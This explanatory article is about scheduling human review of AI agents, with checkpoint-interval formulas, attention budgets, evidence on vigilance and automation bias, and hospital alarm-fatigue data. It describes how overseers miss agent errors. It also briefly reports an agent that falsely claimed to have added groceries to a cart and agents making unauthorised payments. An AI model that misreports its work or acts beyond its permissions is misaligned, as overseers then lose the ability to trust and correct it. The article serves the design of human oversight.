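# Scheduled and event-driven human review of AI agents under limited attention

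## Limited attention and the ways to time a check

Human oversight of AI agents means that a person monitors, approves, corrects or stops what an AI system does while it works on a task. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps. The overseer is the person responsible for checking what one or more agents do. Agents can work for hours, faster than anyone can read, so any oversight arrangement has to specify when the overseer checks, which can be at set times, when a particular event prompts a check, or before every action. All three use the same limited attention. Some of the evidence about timing comes from hospitals, breast-screening programmes and drone crews, which faced this problem before there were AI agents to supervise.

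### What an agent does and what a check is

Most agents now in use run on a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through one of its tools, observes the result, and repeats. ("Plans" here means producing the sort of text a person would produce when planning.) Ordinary software around the model, which the paper calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. A developer can also put an approval checkpoint in the harness, where the loop stops until a person answers.

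Suppose a small charity asks an agent to organise a conference for 80 people. The agent searches for venues, builds a spreadsheet of prices, writes to six hotels, reads their replies, pays a deposit and sends out invitations. That might take 200 steps in an afternoon, most of them trivial. But if the agent misreads a daily rate as the price of the whole event at step 12, every later comparison is wrong, and the results on the screen may not look odd.

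A check is any occasion when the overseer looks at the agent's work and can approve, correct or stop it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that a single check at the end is not enough, because some errors do not show in the finished output and testing beforehand cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible system might take. The harms they list include silently deleted files, unauthorised payments and private data made public. Their position paper does not measure how often such harms occur. The point about testing hardly needs a measurement, though, since people use agents precisely for work whose steps they have not written down.

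The overseer can approve an action before the agent takes it or review the work afterwards. Prior approval can prevent a mistake, but the agent sits idle until someone answers, and the overseer has to judge one step with little view of where it leads. Later review lets the agent keep working and lets the overseer check whether twenty steps make sense together, but any mistake has already happened by then.

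The choice depends largely on reversibility, meaning whether someone can undo an action's effects and how difficult or expensive that would be. The charity can correct its spreadsheet at any time, but it cannot unsend an email and may never recover a non-refundable deposit. Mistakes also get harder to undo over time. The misread price takes a few seconds to fix at step 13, but much more work once six hotels have held rooms because of it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew a similar distinction for industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that an operator can shut a process down by hand if it can safely wait several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she advised against building the plant. Later review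 of an agent's work likewise protects only against damage that is slow enough to stop, or that can still be undone, when the review happens.

### What can start a check

| What starts the check | Everyday example | The same with the conference agent |
|---|---|---|
| The clock | A night nurse looks in on a patient every two hours | The overseer reads the agent's log on the hour |
| A count of steps | A bottling plant's inspector measures every five-hundredth bottle | The agent pauses after every 20 actions |
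| A monitor | A smoke alarm goes off | Software halts any payment above €500 |
| The agent's own question | A decorator rings to ask which white the customer meant | The agent asks whether the 80 guests include the speakers |
| The overseer's decision to look | A parent goes upstairs because the children have gone quiet | The overseer opens the log because no hotel has replied |

Scheduled review starts a check after a set time or number of steps, whatever the agent is doing. If the agent speeds up, an hourly check leaves more steps unseen between looks, while a check every 20 actions leaves the same number unseen but increases the overseer's workload. Either way, somebody has to choose the interval, and too short a one wastes attention while too long a one lets errors pile up.

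The other rows of the table are event-driven review. The trigger is the rule, monitor or judgment that determines when such a check happens. Event-driven review directs attention to where there is some reason to look, but the absence of an alarm may mean either that all is well or that the monitor missed something. The absence of questions from the agent is just as ambiguous. Reid and colleagues note that language models often misstate how confident they are, and an agent that has misread a price with full confidence has no reason to ask about it. Bainbridge raised a similar problem with plant alarms, asking who would notice when the alarm system itself had stopped working. A scheduled check is one answer, because it happens whether or not an alarm has gone off.

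A permission prompt is a request that the overseer approve one action before the agent takes it. Developers can reserve prompts for payments or deletions, or require one for every action. Requiring one for every action is still event-driven review, but the overseer can no longer use the prompts to tell which actions deserve a closer look.

### The attention budget

An overseer's attention budget is the number of minutes of careful review that person can give in a period. The basic sum is short:

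minutes needed per hour = agents × checks per agent per hour × minutes per check

If 10 agents each make 6 requests an hour and the overseer spends 1 minute on each request, reviews fill the whole hour (10 × 6 × 1 = 60 minutes). That leaves no time for a break, the overseer's own work, or a request that needs five minutes of thought. An overseer who can spare only half of each hour can handle at most 5 agents.

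One overseer can handle even fewer agents than those figures suggest. Requests arrive in clusters rather than one a minute, and an overseer who is busy for all 60 minutes has no spare time to catch up, so agents wait. Allowing one minute per check also assumes that the overseer already knows what the agent was doing. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually run plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the state of the process. An overseer who switches among ten agents has to regain some of that understanding at every switch. If remembering takes two minutes and judging takes one, ten agents need 180 minutes of attention an hour, and one person can manage three (3 agents × 6 checks × 3 minutes = 54 minutes).

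When the total review time exceeds the budget, the easiest thing to cut is the length of each check. An overseer given 20 agents instead of 10 can still stay within the hour by spending 30 seconds on each request. If the checks become short enough, the overseer ends up rubber-stamping, which means approving requests without examining them. A log of approvals would look much the same whether or not the overseer had examined the requests, because every request would still be answered on time. The main limitation of the arithmetic is its assumption that a minute of review is worth the same whenever it comes and whatever the overseer is looking at.

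### How scrutiny weakens

Psychologists and designers have described several ways that assumption fails, and it is easy to lump them all together as tiredness.

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more and more requests. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve prompt after prompt to keep an agent moving and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The decline comes from repetition. After approving a hundred harmless requests, an overseer expects the next one to be harmless too and approves it without a closer look. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite on the tedium of supervising coding agents is self-report, which is good evidence that people feel the effect but weaker evidence of how many errors it lets through.

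Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. It doesn't have to develop over time, so it can affect the first request of the day. It can also lead to inaction, as when an overseer takes the absence of a warning as proof that nothing needs attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on automation bias alongside those on complacency, the slack monitoring of a machine that people trust. Earlier researchers had mostly treated the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model of both, centred on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Most people who use agents work in similar conditions, since they typically have their own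 job to do while the agent runs. Mitchell and colleagues give examples from software, where experienced developers treat an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

The vigilance decrement is people's tendency to get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch. Research on it began after British radar observers, flying long patrols over the Bay of Biscay during the Second World War, missed more and more of the blips that marked German submarines, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he published the results in 1948.

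Mackworth built an imitation of the radar operator's task, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second, and had to report when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred movements. Some people watched for two hours without a break, while others did two half-hour sessions with a half-hour rest between them. Detection dropped after the first 30 minutes and stayed low. The National Academies' review *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports an early loss of about 10 percent and a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. The half-hour rest restored performance completely.

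Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline by what he told participants. According to Shalev, some heard that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then, but this made no difference. A telephone message an hour in, urging them to try harder, sharply improved performance. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute the improvement to the interruption. In their account, a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, while urging people to be attentive had no effect. They also describe a later experiment in which a 30-second pause every five minutes markedly reduced it. This is encouraging for people designing oversight, because breaks are much easier to arrange than extra effort.

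Researchers still disagree about what declines during a long watch. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell a signal from background, from the criterion, which is how sure the observer has to be before reporting a signal. Some early experiments found that sensitivity fell during a watch. Others found that sensitivity held steady but people became more reluctant to report. Klein and Feltmate add the simpler possibility that people stop looking for part of a long watch. The difference would matter for overseeing agents, because a better display will not do much to help an overseer who notices something odd in the log but doesn't report it because their criterion has shifted.

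The laboratory work also favours scheduled checks, though perhaps only modestly. The National Academies' review reports that people detect signals faster and more accurately when the signals come at regular intervals, and do worse when background events arrive unpredictably, because they can no longer rest in the gaps. But these experiments used flashes and pointers a few seconds apart, and reading an agent's log is much more demanding than spotting a flash.

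The charity's overseer could miss the same bad payment, €8,000 for an €800 deposit, in any of these ways. They might approve it without checking because it is the sixtieth request of the day. They might have the hotel's invoice open and still trust the agent's figure over it. Or the payment might appear only as a line in a scrolling log that they have been watching for fifty minutes. Fewer requests would help in the first case, and breaks would help with the log. Neither does much about the ignored invoice. Having the overseer read the invoice before seeing the agent's figure would probably help more there.

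### Skill and legal duties

Bainbridge took the half-hour limit from Mackworth's work and concluded that people cannot do the basic job of watching for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Plants made operators keep a written log to force them to look, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. With an alarm watching for faults, the person's job is to step in when it sounds. The irony that made her paper famous is that automation leaves people least practised when they are most needed. Skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent months watching a machine may no longer be an expert. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator.

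Her paper bases its argument on process plants and flight decks and reports no experiment of its own. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, where they describe the evidence as still emerging. The mechanism applies easily enough to agents. A developer who has let agents write all the code for a year will probably need more than a minute to judge a difficult change. If so, lost skill increases the total attention required by making checks longer.

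Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it for anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. The article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate" and does not set how often reviews must take place. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products.

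## Scheduled confirmations in multi-step computer tasks

The AI Act sets no interval between checks, and most agent products leave the timing to the user. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) examined nine agent systems and found that requests for confirmation were very rare. Most of the systems ran a task from start to finish and then presented the result. The few that paused did so to get missing information, such as a password or card number, rather than to have the user check the work so far. Zhou and colleagues treated the timing of checks as a scheduling problem, solved it for tasks with a known number of steps, and tested the resulting schedules with 48 people. They aimed to minimise time, so their results are only indirect evidence about attention.

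### How people look for an agent's mistake

The work began with eight people, who each used AI agents for five tasks in a 45-minute session. The tasks were planning a trip, filling an online grocery cart with pizza ingredients, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, editing a photograph and playing the cooking game Overcooked. The agents were Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use, all real products. Participants checked every step of the first task to get used to the agent. For the other four, they thought aloud as they went and checked only at the end.

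The agents made mistakes that someone glancing at the final summary could miss. One reported adding groceries that were not in the cart at the end of the run. Others picked the wrong dates for a booking or copied invoice amounts incorrectly.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. ChatGPT Agent let them take over the screen at any moment, but six of the eight said this kind of control still left them unsure when to check. They had to watch the whole run to catch an error as it happened, which left little benefit from the automation. They also did not want to approve every step, and one said they would rather do the job themselves than check that often.

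When something had gone wrong, most participants followed the same routine, which Zhou and colleagues call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. The person checks whether the current state is right. If it is wrong, they go back and read forward through the history to the first bad step. They tell the agent what went wrong there, and the agent repeats everything from that step on.

Suppose the overseer of the charity's conference agent opens the price spreadsheet at step 30 and the totals look odd. The overseer has not checked any of the work yet, so they read forward from step 1, find the misread daily rate at step 12, explain the error, and wait while the agent repeats steps 12 to 30. If the overseer had confirmed the work at step 10 and looked again at step 15, they would have inspected only steps 11 and 12, and the agent would have repeated only steps 12 to 15.

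### Working out the best schedule

In the model, each step of the task has a probability of being right. Once the agent gets a step wrong, every later state counts as wrong until somebody fixes the error. Only a check reveals whether the current state is right, and Zhou and colleagues assume that the check is always accurate.

Suppose the person has verified the work up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task, E(i, j), is:

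E(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(steps i+1 to j all right) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j. V(i) is the expected remaining time from step i if every later check comes at the best moment, so it is the smallest E(i, j) over all possible j. The first term is the time to make the check itself. The second covers the case in which no step fails and the person carries on from step j. The bracket covers an error at step m. The person reads forward from the last verified step to the error and explains it, the agent repeats steps m to j, and the work is again known to be right only up to step m−1. The chance that the first error falls at m is the chance that every earlier step succeeded times the chance that m failed. If each step is 90 percent reliable, the first error falls at the third step with probability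 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8 percent.

Dynamic programming finds the schedule by solving the shortest pieces of the problem first and reusing the answers. It starts at the last step, which is always checked, and works backwards, recording the best next check for every possible starting point. Correction time does not affect the schedule, because the person has to explain every error no matter when they find it. If the agent changes its plan partway through, the same calculation can run again on the remaining steps.

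The paper's example has five steps with reliabilities of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent, and each confirmation, diagnosis and repeated step takes one unit of time. In the published schedule, the best checks after step 1 come at steps 2, 3 and 5, so step 4 has no check of its own.

The last jump is easy to verify by hand. From step 4, the final check costs 1 unit, and with probability 0.15 it turns up an error that adds 1 unit of diagnosis and 1 of redoing and puts the work back at step 4. So V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V(4)), which comes to 1.53. From step 3, checking at step 4 and then at step 5 takes 3.06 units on average, while one check at step 5 takes 2.39. (The same arithmetic from step 2 favours going straight to step 5, at 3.2 units against 3.7 for stopping at step 3, so the published schedule seems to depend on some detail that the printed equation leaves out.)

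Zhou and colleagues also varied the inputs for a 16-step image-editing task. When each step was at most 70 percent reliable, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly when reliability rose above 80 percent. The best schedule had extra checks around a run of four less reliable steps in the middle of a task, and longer gaps between checks when confirmation was slower.

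In a separate simulation, they compared their schedules with random ones, in which every step had the same chance of becoming a checkpoint. Too few checks led to long rollbacks, and too many wasted time on confirmation. The calculated schedule did only slightly better than the best random one, which used the same number of checks. Getting the number of checks roughly right seems to matter more than getting their positions right, at least when all the steps are about equally reliable.

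### The experiment with 48 people

The main study compared the calculated schedules with a single confirmation at the end. Zhou and colleagues built a simulated agent with fixed speed and fixed mistakes, so that only the timing of the confirmations would differ. They took the mistakes from failures they had seen in real agents, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item. The times for confirming and diagnosing came from a pilot study with ten people.

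Each of the 48 participants did every kind of task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a check at the end. The two versions differed in content but had an error in the same position, and the order varied between participants. A seventh trial contained no error, so that participants would not always expect one. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes.

| Task | Steps | Reliability assumed per step | Chance of a faultless run | Time saved by intermediate checks |
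|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 34% | 48 seconds (17.4%) |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 32% | 17 seconds (7.5%) |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 31% | 49 seconds (15.6%) |

Intermediate checks cut the average completion time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54 percent. Nearly all of the benefit came from early errors, where the checks saved about 29 percent of the time. For errors in the middle, they saved about 2 percent. For late errors, they made the task 4.5 percent slower, because the earlier checks had found nothing and there was little to redo.

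In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) conclude that a fixed number of checks should be concentrated near the start of a task. They proved that, under their assumptions, the gaps between checks should never shrink as the work goes on, and they tested the idea on agents writing literature reviews and building web pages. In their model, the agent only partly knows what the person intends and drifts away from it between checks. They also assume that each later check takes more effort because there is more to read, which by itself favors early checks. An overseer who reads only what is new since the last check has less reason to concentrate checks near the start.

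The 13.54 percent saving comes from a paired comparison in which every trial contained a planted error. At the reliabilities in the table, about a third of real runs would contain no errors, and the intermediate checks in those runs would add work without any benefit. Some real runs would contain two or three errors, which would tend to increase the average saving, but for a very reliable agent it would certainly be smaller than 13.54 percent.

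Completion time also differs from the attention a task requires. The average trial took 247 seconds, including 196 for the agent's execution, 32 for confirmation and 22 for diagnosis. Intermediate checks reduced diagnosis time by 17 percent and redo time by 22 percent, but participants spent more time confirming. Zhou and colleagues do not give that increase in seconds, but their other figures imply about 17. If the 22 percent applies to all execution time, which is the reading that fits the totals, execution fell by around 48 seconds and diagnosis by around 4, yet the total fell by only 36. On that estimate, intermediate checks used roughly 12 seconds more of a person's attention per task and saved 36 seconds of elapsed time. That is worthwhile for someone watching a single agent, but less clearly so for an overseer whose review time is limited.

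Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81 percent) preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred one at the end and two had no preference. In the survey, 63 percent agreed that intermediate checks lowered their cognitive burden, and 77 percent disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. Participants gave these opinions after 15 minutes of unusually attentive work, with no job of their own to get back to between checks. Each confirmation took 38 percent less time, because people had only the latest steps to think about. Zhou and colleagues used no standard workload questionnaire and did not report what share of the errors participants caught, so the study establishes a saving in time and a clear preference but provides little evidence about error detection.

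### A rule for the interval

The dynamic programme needs a reliability figure for every step, and few overseers have one. A cruder rule needs three numbers and suits an agent that runs for hours without a fixed plan. Let c be the minutes one review takes, λ the number of errors the agent makes per hour, and d the minutes of work lost for each hour an error goes unnoticed. If the overseer reviews every T hours, the cost per hour is:

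c/T + λdT/2

The first part is the reviewing. The second is the loss from errors, since an error is as likely to occur just after a review as just before one and therefore waits half an interval on average. Longer gaps shrink the first part and increase the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives −c/T² + λd/2 = 0, so the best interval is:

T = √(2c/(λd))

If a review takes 5 minutes, errors occur once every ten hours on average (λ = 0.1), and each hour an error goes unnoticed wastes an hour of work (d = 60), the best interval between reviews is √(10/6), or about 1.3 hours. Reviews then take 3.9 minutes per hour, and undetected errors waste another 3.9. These two amounts are always equal at the best interval.

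The minimum is fairly flat. Reviewing twice as often or half as often raises the total by 25 percent, from 7.7 to 9.7 minutes an hour. Because the best review frequency varies with the square root of the error rate, an overseer would have to misjudge the error rate by a factor of four to be that far off. This tolerance matters because almost nobody knows their agent's error rate to within a factor of two.

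Computer engineers know this as the Young/Daly rule. A program that runs for days saves its state at intervals, so that a crash destroys only the work since the last save. If a save takes C hours and crashes come M hours apart on average, the best interval is about √(2CM) hours. This is the same formula with λ = 1/M and an hour lost for every hour of work destroyed. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) proves that the average loss is half an interval whatever the statistical pattern of the faults. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) extends the rule, as a first approximation, to errors that the computer detects only after a delay. This is closer to the situation of someone reading an agent's log.

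Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a months-long job that trained a language model on 504 graphics processors. During the longest phase, a save took about 18 seconds and an abnormal stop occurred about every 56 hours, so the rule gives a best interval of 45 minutes. The operators saved every 133.5 minutes instead. Saving and lost work together took 2.2 percent of running time, against about 1.3 percent at the optimum, so an interval three times too long wasted less than one percent of the run. Across 23 abnormal stops, the average loss was 0.98 hours, a little under half the usual interval. Lablup cautions that the stops were not random, because operators often ended a run deliberately just after a save, when little work would be lost.

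Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a similar law for checking the work of a language model. Their agent performs a chain of dependent steps, each wrong with probability ε, and a verifier examines the work after every k steps. If it finds an error, the agent discards the whole segment and starts it again. When errors are rare and a check takes little work relative to the gap between errors, the best k is about √(v/ε), where v is the work of one check measured in steps. The formula lacks the factor of 2 in the law for crashes because an error here wastes the full segment, while a crash wastes only half of one on average.

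A test of the law used GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, with a measured error rate of 4.9 percent per step. The law predicted that, among the tested intervals, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps would require the least total work when a check took as much work as 1, 4 and 16 steps, respectively. The measurements agreed in all three cases. However, the verifier was a short program that could not be wrong, unlike any human reviewer.

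Zhao and colleagues also point out that if the effort of a check grows in proportion to the number of steps checked, waiting saves nothing and the best policy is to verify every step. Human reviews have a fixed part, such as opening the log and remembering what the agent was doing, and a part that grows with the amount to read. If a review takes a + bT minutes, the hourly loss is a/T + b + λdT/2, and b has no effect on the best interval. So c in the simple rule should be only the fixed part. If 2 of the 5 minutes are fixed, the best interval falls from 77 minutes to 49.

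The square-root relationship also applies when an agent's quality drifts over weeks. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derived it for human evaluation of an agent that conducts job interviews, replacing the error rate with the rate at which reliability drifts. In their formulation, continuous evaluation would be best only if the drift were infinitely fast or evaluation were free. They also found that estimated error rates can be unreliable. Two people who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations, so an agent could appear to get worse just because a stricter reviewer had joined.

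An overseer with no estimate can use the result of each check to decide how long to wait before the next. *Cadence* (2026) describes a scheduler for coding agents that lengthens the interval between inspections by a fixed number of steps, up to a maximum, whenever an inspection leads only to light advice. After serious trouble, it returns to the short starting interval. The inspector is software, but a person could follow the same procedure. The drawback is that a run of good results would make the interval longest just before the next failure.

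### Dividing a fixed budget among many agents

So far we have assumed that the overseer has as much time as the rule requires. In the example, the rule requires 3.9 minutes of review per agent each hour, so an overseer with 30 minutes an hour can review seven agents. Eight agents would require 31.2 minutes, which is more than the overseer has.

Suppose N agents share B minutes of review time per hour, and each review takes c minutes. Reviewing every agent once every T hours takes Nc/T minutes per hour. This cannot exceed B, so T must be at least Nc/B. At that shortest interval, the loss term is λdcN/(2B) per agent. The loss per agent is therefore proportional to N, and the total loss is proportional to N².

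| Agents | Interval between reviews of one agent | Loss per agent-hour | Total loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 hours (budget not binding) | 3.9 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 10 | 1.7 hours | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 20 | 3.3 hours | 10 minutes | 200 minutes |
| 40 | 6.7 hours | 20 minutes | 800 minutes |

With 20 agents, the overseer checks each one every 3.3 hours, and every agent loses 10 minutes of work per hour to mistakes nobody has noticed yet. The overseer is no busier than with 10 agents, but each agent gets less done, and that loss is harder to see.

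Adding an agent also makes the existing ones worse, because each waits longer for review. Going from 20 agents to 21 raises the total loss by about 20 minutes an hour, half from the new agent's own errors and half from the longer waits for the other 20. Under these numbers, a twenty-first agent is worth running only if it produces more than 20 minutes' worth of useful work per hour. This calculation covers only review time, and the number of machines a person can keep usefully at work, called fan-out, depends on more than that.

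These figures may be too optimistic for large numbers of agents, because they assume each review takes 5 minutes, no matter how much work has accumulated. If an hour of an agent's work takes 2 minutes to read, a 30-minute budget covers at most 15 agents, however the reviews are spaced. With more than 15, the overseer has to skim or leave some work unread.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable review load for each reviewer in advance, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When the load exceeds the limit, they recommend that the system slow the work, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. In the formula, pausing agents lowers N and adding reviewers raises B. Slowing an agent reduces its errors per hour, but also its output. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) likewise treats human attention as a finite budget, and also accounts for reviewers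 tiring as requests pile up.

### Harm, missed errors and event-driven checks

The experiment used reliabilities from earlier agents, and newer agents make fewer mistakes. Zhou and colleagues found that at 99 percent reliability per step, the best schedule for the 16-step task shrinks to one check at the end, although about 15 percent of runs would still contain an error. Waiting until the end is sensible if correcting an error only means that the agent spends another ten seconds on each repeated step. It is a poor policy if an early step can do something irreversible, such as emailing the guest list to the wrong people.

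The interval rule gives a different result because it depends on the product of λ and d. If errors become ten times rarer but each unnoticed hour does ten times more harm, λd is unchanged and the best interval is still 1.3 hours. Better reliability is therefore a reason to check less often only if the stakes stay the same. The harm from an error can rise as the error rate falls, because people hand more important work to agents that have proved reliable.

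Neither model helps much with damage that happens all at once. Suppose each error immediately costs a fixed amount F, such as a non-refundable deposit paid to the wrong hotel. This adds λF to the hourly cost whatever the interval, so F doesn't affect the best T. Such losses call for approval before the agent acts. As future work, Zhou and colleagues propose mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. They also suggest adding money, distress and risk to the redo term. This would preserve more intermediate checks at high reliability, but someone would first have to convert harms such as a privacy breach into minutes.

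Both models assume a reviewer who never misses an error. But Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people reading an agent's step-by-step record missed small but consequential errors. If a reviewer catches an error only half the time at each look, the error goes unnoticed three times as long on average, and the loss in the table triples.

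The experiment compared one kind of schedule with a single confirmation at the end. It did not test event-driven checks, such as a monitor that stops the agent when something looks wrong, or a plain check every four steps. The interval rule gives a rough idea of how much time a trigger could save. If one caught half the errors as they happened, scheduled reviews would have only the other half to find, and the best interval would lengthen from 1.3 to 1.8 hours. The combined time lost to reviews and undetected errors would fall from 7.7 to 5.5 minutes an hour. The trigger would save time overall only if answering its alarms, including the false ones, took less than about 2.3 minutes per agent-hour.

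## Hospital alarms and the reliability of triggers

The time a trigger saves depends on how reliable its sensor is. Control engineers have calculated the benefit of a perfect sensor, and hospitals have long experience with unreliable ones.

### The best case for a trigger

Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, compared two ways of keeping a randomly moving quantity close to zero. The quantity follows a Wiener process, the continuous version of a random walk, so its expected squared distance from the starting point grows in proportion to time. With periodic sampling, a controller resets the quantity to zero at fixed intervals. With event-based sampling, the controller resets it only when it has moved a distance d from zero.

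Suppose the overseer monitors the gap between the charity's spending and its budget, and an hour without correction typically produces a gap of €100. If the overseer corrects the gap every hour, its expected square, measured in hundreds of euros, rises from 0 to 1 during the hour and averages 1/2. Now suppose the overseer corrects the gap only when an alarm goes off at d = €100. The average time between alarms is d², which is again one hour, but the gap spends most of that time near zero and its average square is d²/6, or 1/6. The trigger cuts the error variance to a third with the same number of corrections, and the typical gap falls from €71 to €41.

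Some scheduled corrections come in hours when the gap happened to stay small. In other hours, the gap passes €100 and keeps growing. The trigger avoids both problems, and an overseer on a schedule would have to correct every 20 minutes to match it. Åström and Bernhardsson also give a larger ratio, 4.7, but it compares gradual periodic corrections with instant triggered ones, while the ratio of 3 reflects only the difference in timing.

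According to *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026), several later papers have proved that a threshold of this kind is the best rule for a Wiener process when the average sampling rate is limited and the estimate stays at the last sampled value. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) found the same advantage over periodic control in a class of more complicated, second-order systems.

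The analysis so far counts corrections but not the effort of monitoring. It also assumes that the sensor measures the gap exactly at every moment, so the absence of an alarm means the gap is below €100. Åström and Bernhardsson also considered a sensor that takes readings at short intervals, and found little loss as long as it reads much more often than the controller acts, but each reading was still exact. Software can total an agent's payments that precisely, but no instrument measures whether an email is misleading or whether anybody still needed a deleted file.

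### Patient monitors

A bedside monitor in an intensive care unit tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm (arrhythmia). This is a clear example of event-driven review, since no nurse could watch every trace.

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm for all 461 patients treated in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which comes to 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

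Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 arrhythmia alarms of six types, using seven heart traces and, where necessary, blood pressure and oxygen readings. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95 percent. Of all the alarms, they found that 88.8 percent were false. A single patient had generated 45 percent of the total, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 percent of the other patients' alarms were false too.

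Some false alarms came from movement. Toothbrushing can make six of the seven traces resemble a lethal arrhythmia while the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. The patient with 5,725 alarms had a heartbeat that was faint in the limb traces but clear in the chest trace. The software did not make full use of the chest trace, so it undercounted the beats and kept reporting that the heart had slowed or stopped.

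Other alarms were accurate but useless. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just over the default limit of 130, and nobody raised the limit. The resulting alarms, together with repeated alarms for a rhythm disorder the staff already knew about, averaged 211 an hour for six days. Researchers therefore distinguish false alarms from nonactionable ones, which include correct alarms that call for no response.

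Staff with alarm fatigue have become desensitised to alarms, so they respond slowly, silence them without looking or stop noticing them. The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) describes a 60-year-old man with a head injury whose monitor signalled a rising heart rate and falling oxygen. Staff responded an hour later, after another alarm indicated that he had stopped breathing, and he died. The Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. It lists alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor. In 36 of the events somebody had wrongly turned an alarm off, and in 30 the alarm system was absent or inadequate.

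Hospitals report such events voluntarily, and the Commission warns that its figures don't show how often they happen or whether they are becoming more common. The figures also leave out the patients whom alarms saved. So the reports show that ignored alarms can kill, but not whether having fewer alarms would make a hospital safer.

### The base-rate sum

Poor sensors explain only part of the problem. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even a very sensitive detector with a strict threshold can give mostly false warnings when the danger is rare, because there are many more harmless cases to misjudge.

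Let p be the share of actions that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous actions that the trigger catches, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and the trigger catches 90 percent of those. The first two columns of figures compare two false-alarm rates over 100,000 actions. The third uses the lower false-alarm rate with an agent that takes dangerous actions one-tenth as often.

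| | 1 in 1,000 dangerous, 5% false-alarm rate | 1 in 1,000 dangerous, 0.5% false-alarm rate | 1 in 10,000 dangerous, 0.5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 500 | 500 |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 1 in 56 | about 1 in 7 | about 1 in 56 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 10 | 10 | 1 |

If a trigger catches 90 percent of dangerous actions and correctly ignores 95 percent of harmless ones, an overseer would open 55 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Catching every dangerous action would barely help, since only 1 alarm in 51 would then be real. Cutting false alarms helps much more. As the last column shows, improving the agent makes each alarm less likely to be real even though the trigger is the same, which is more awkward for designers. The same calculation applies to the classifier that can replace permission prompts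 in a coding agent and to software that sorts mammograms by risk.

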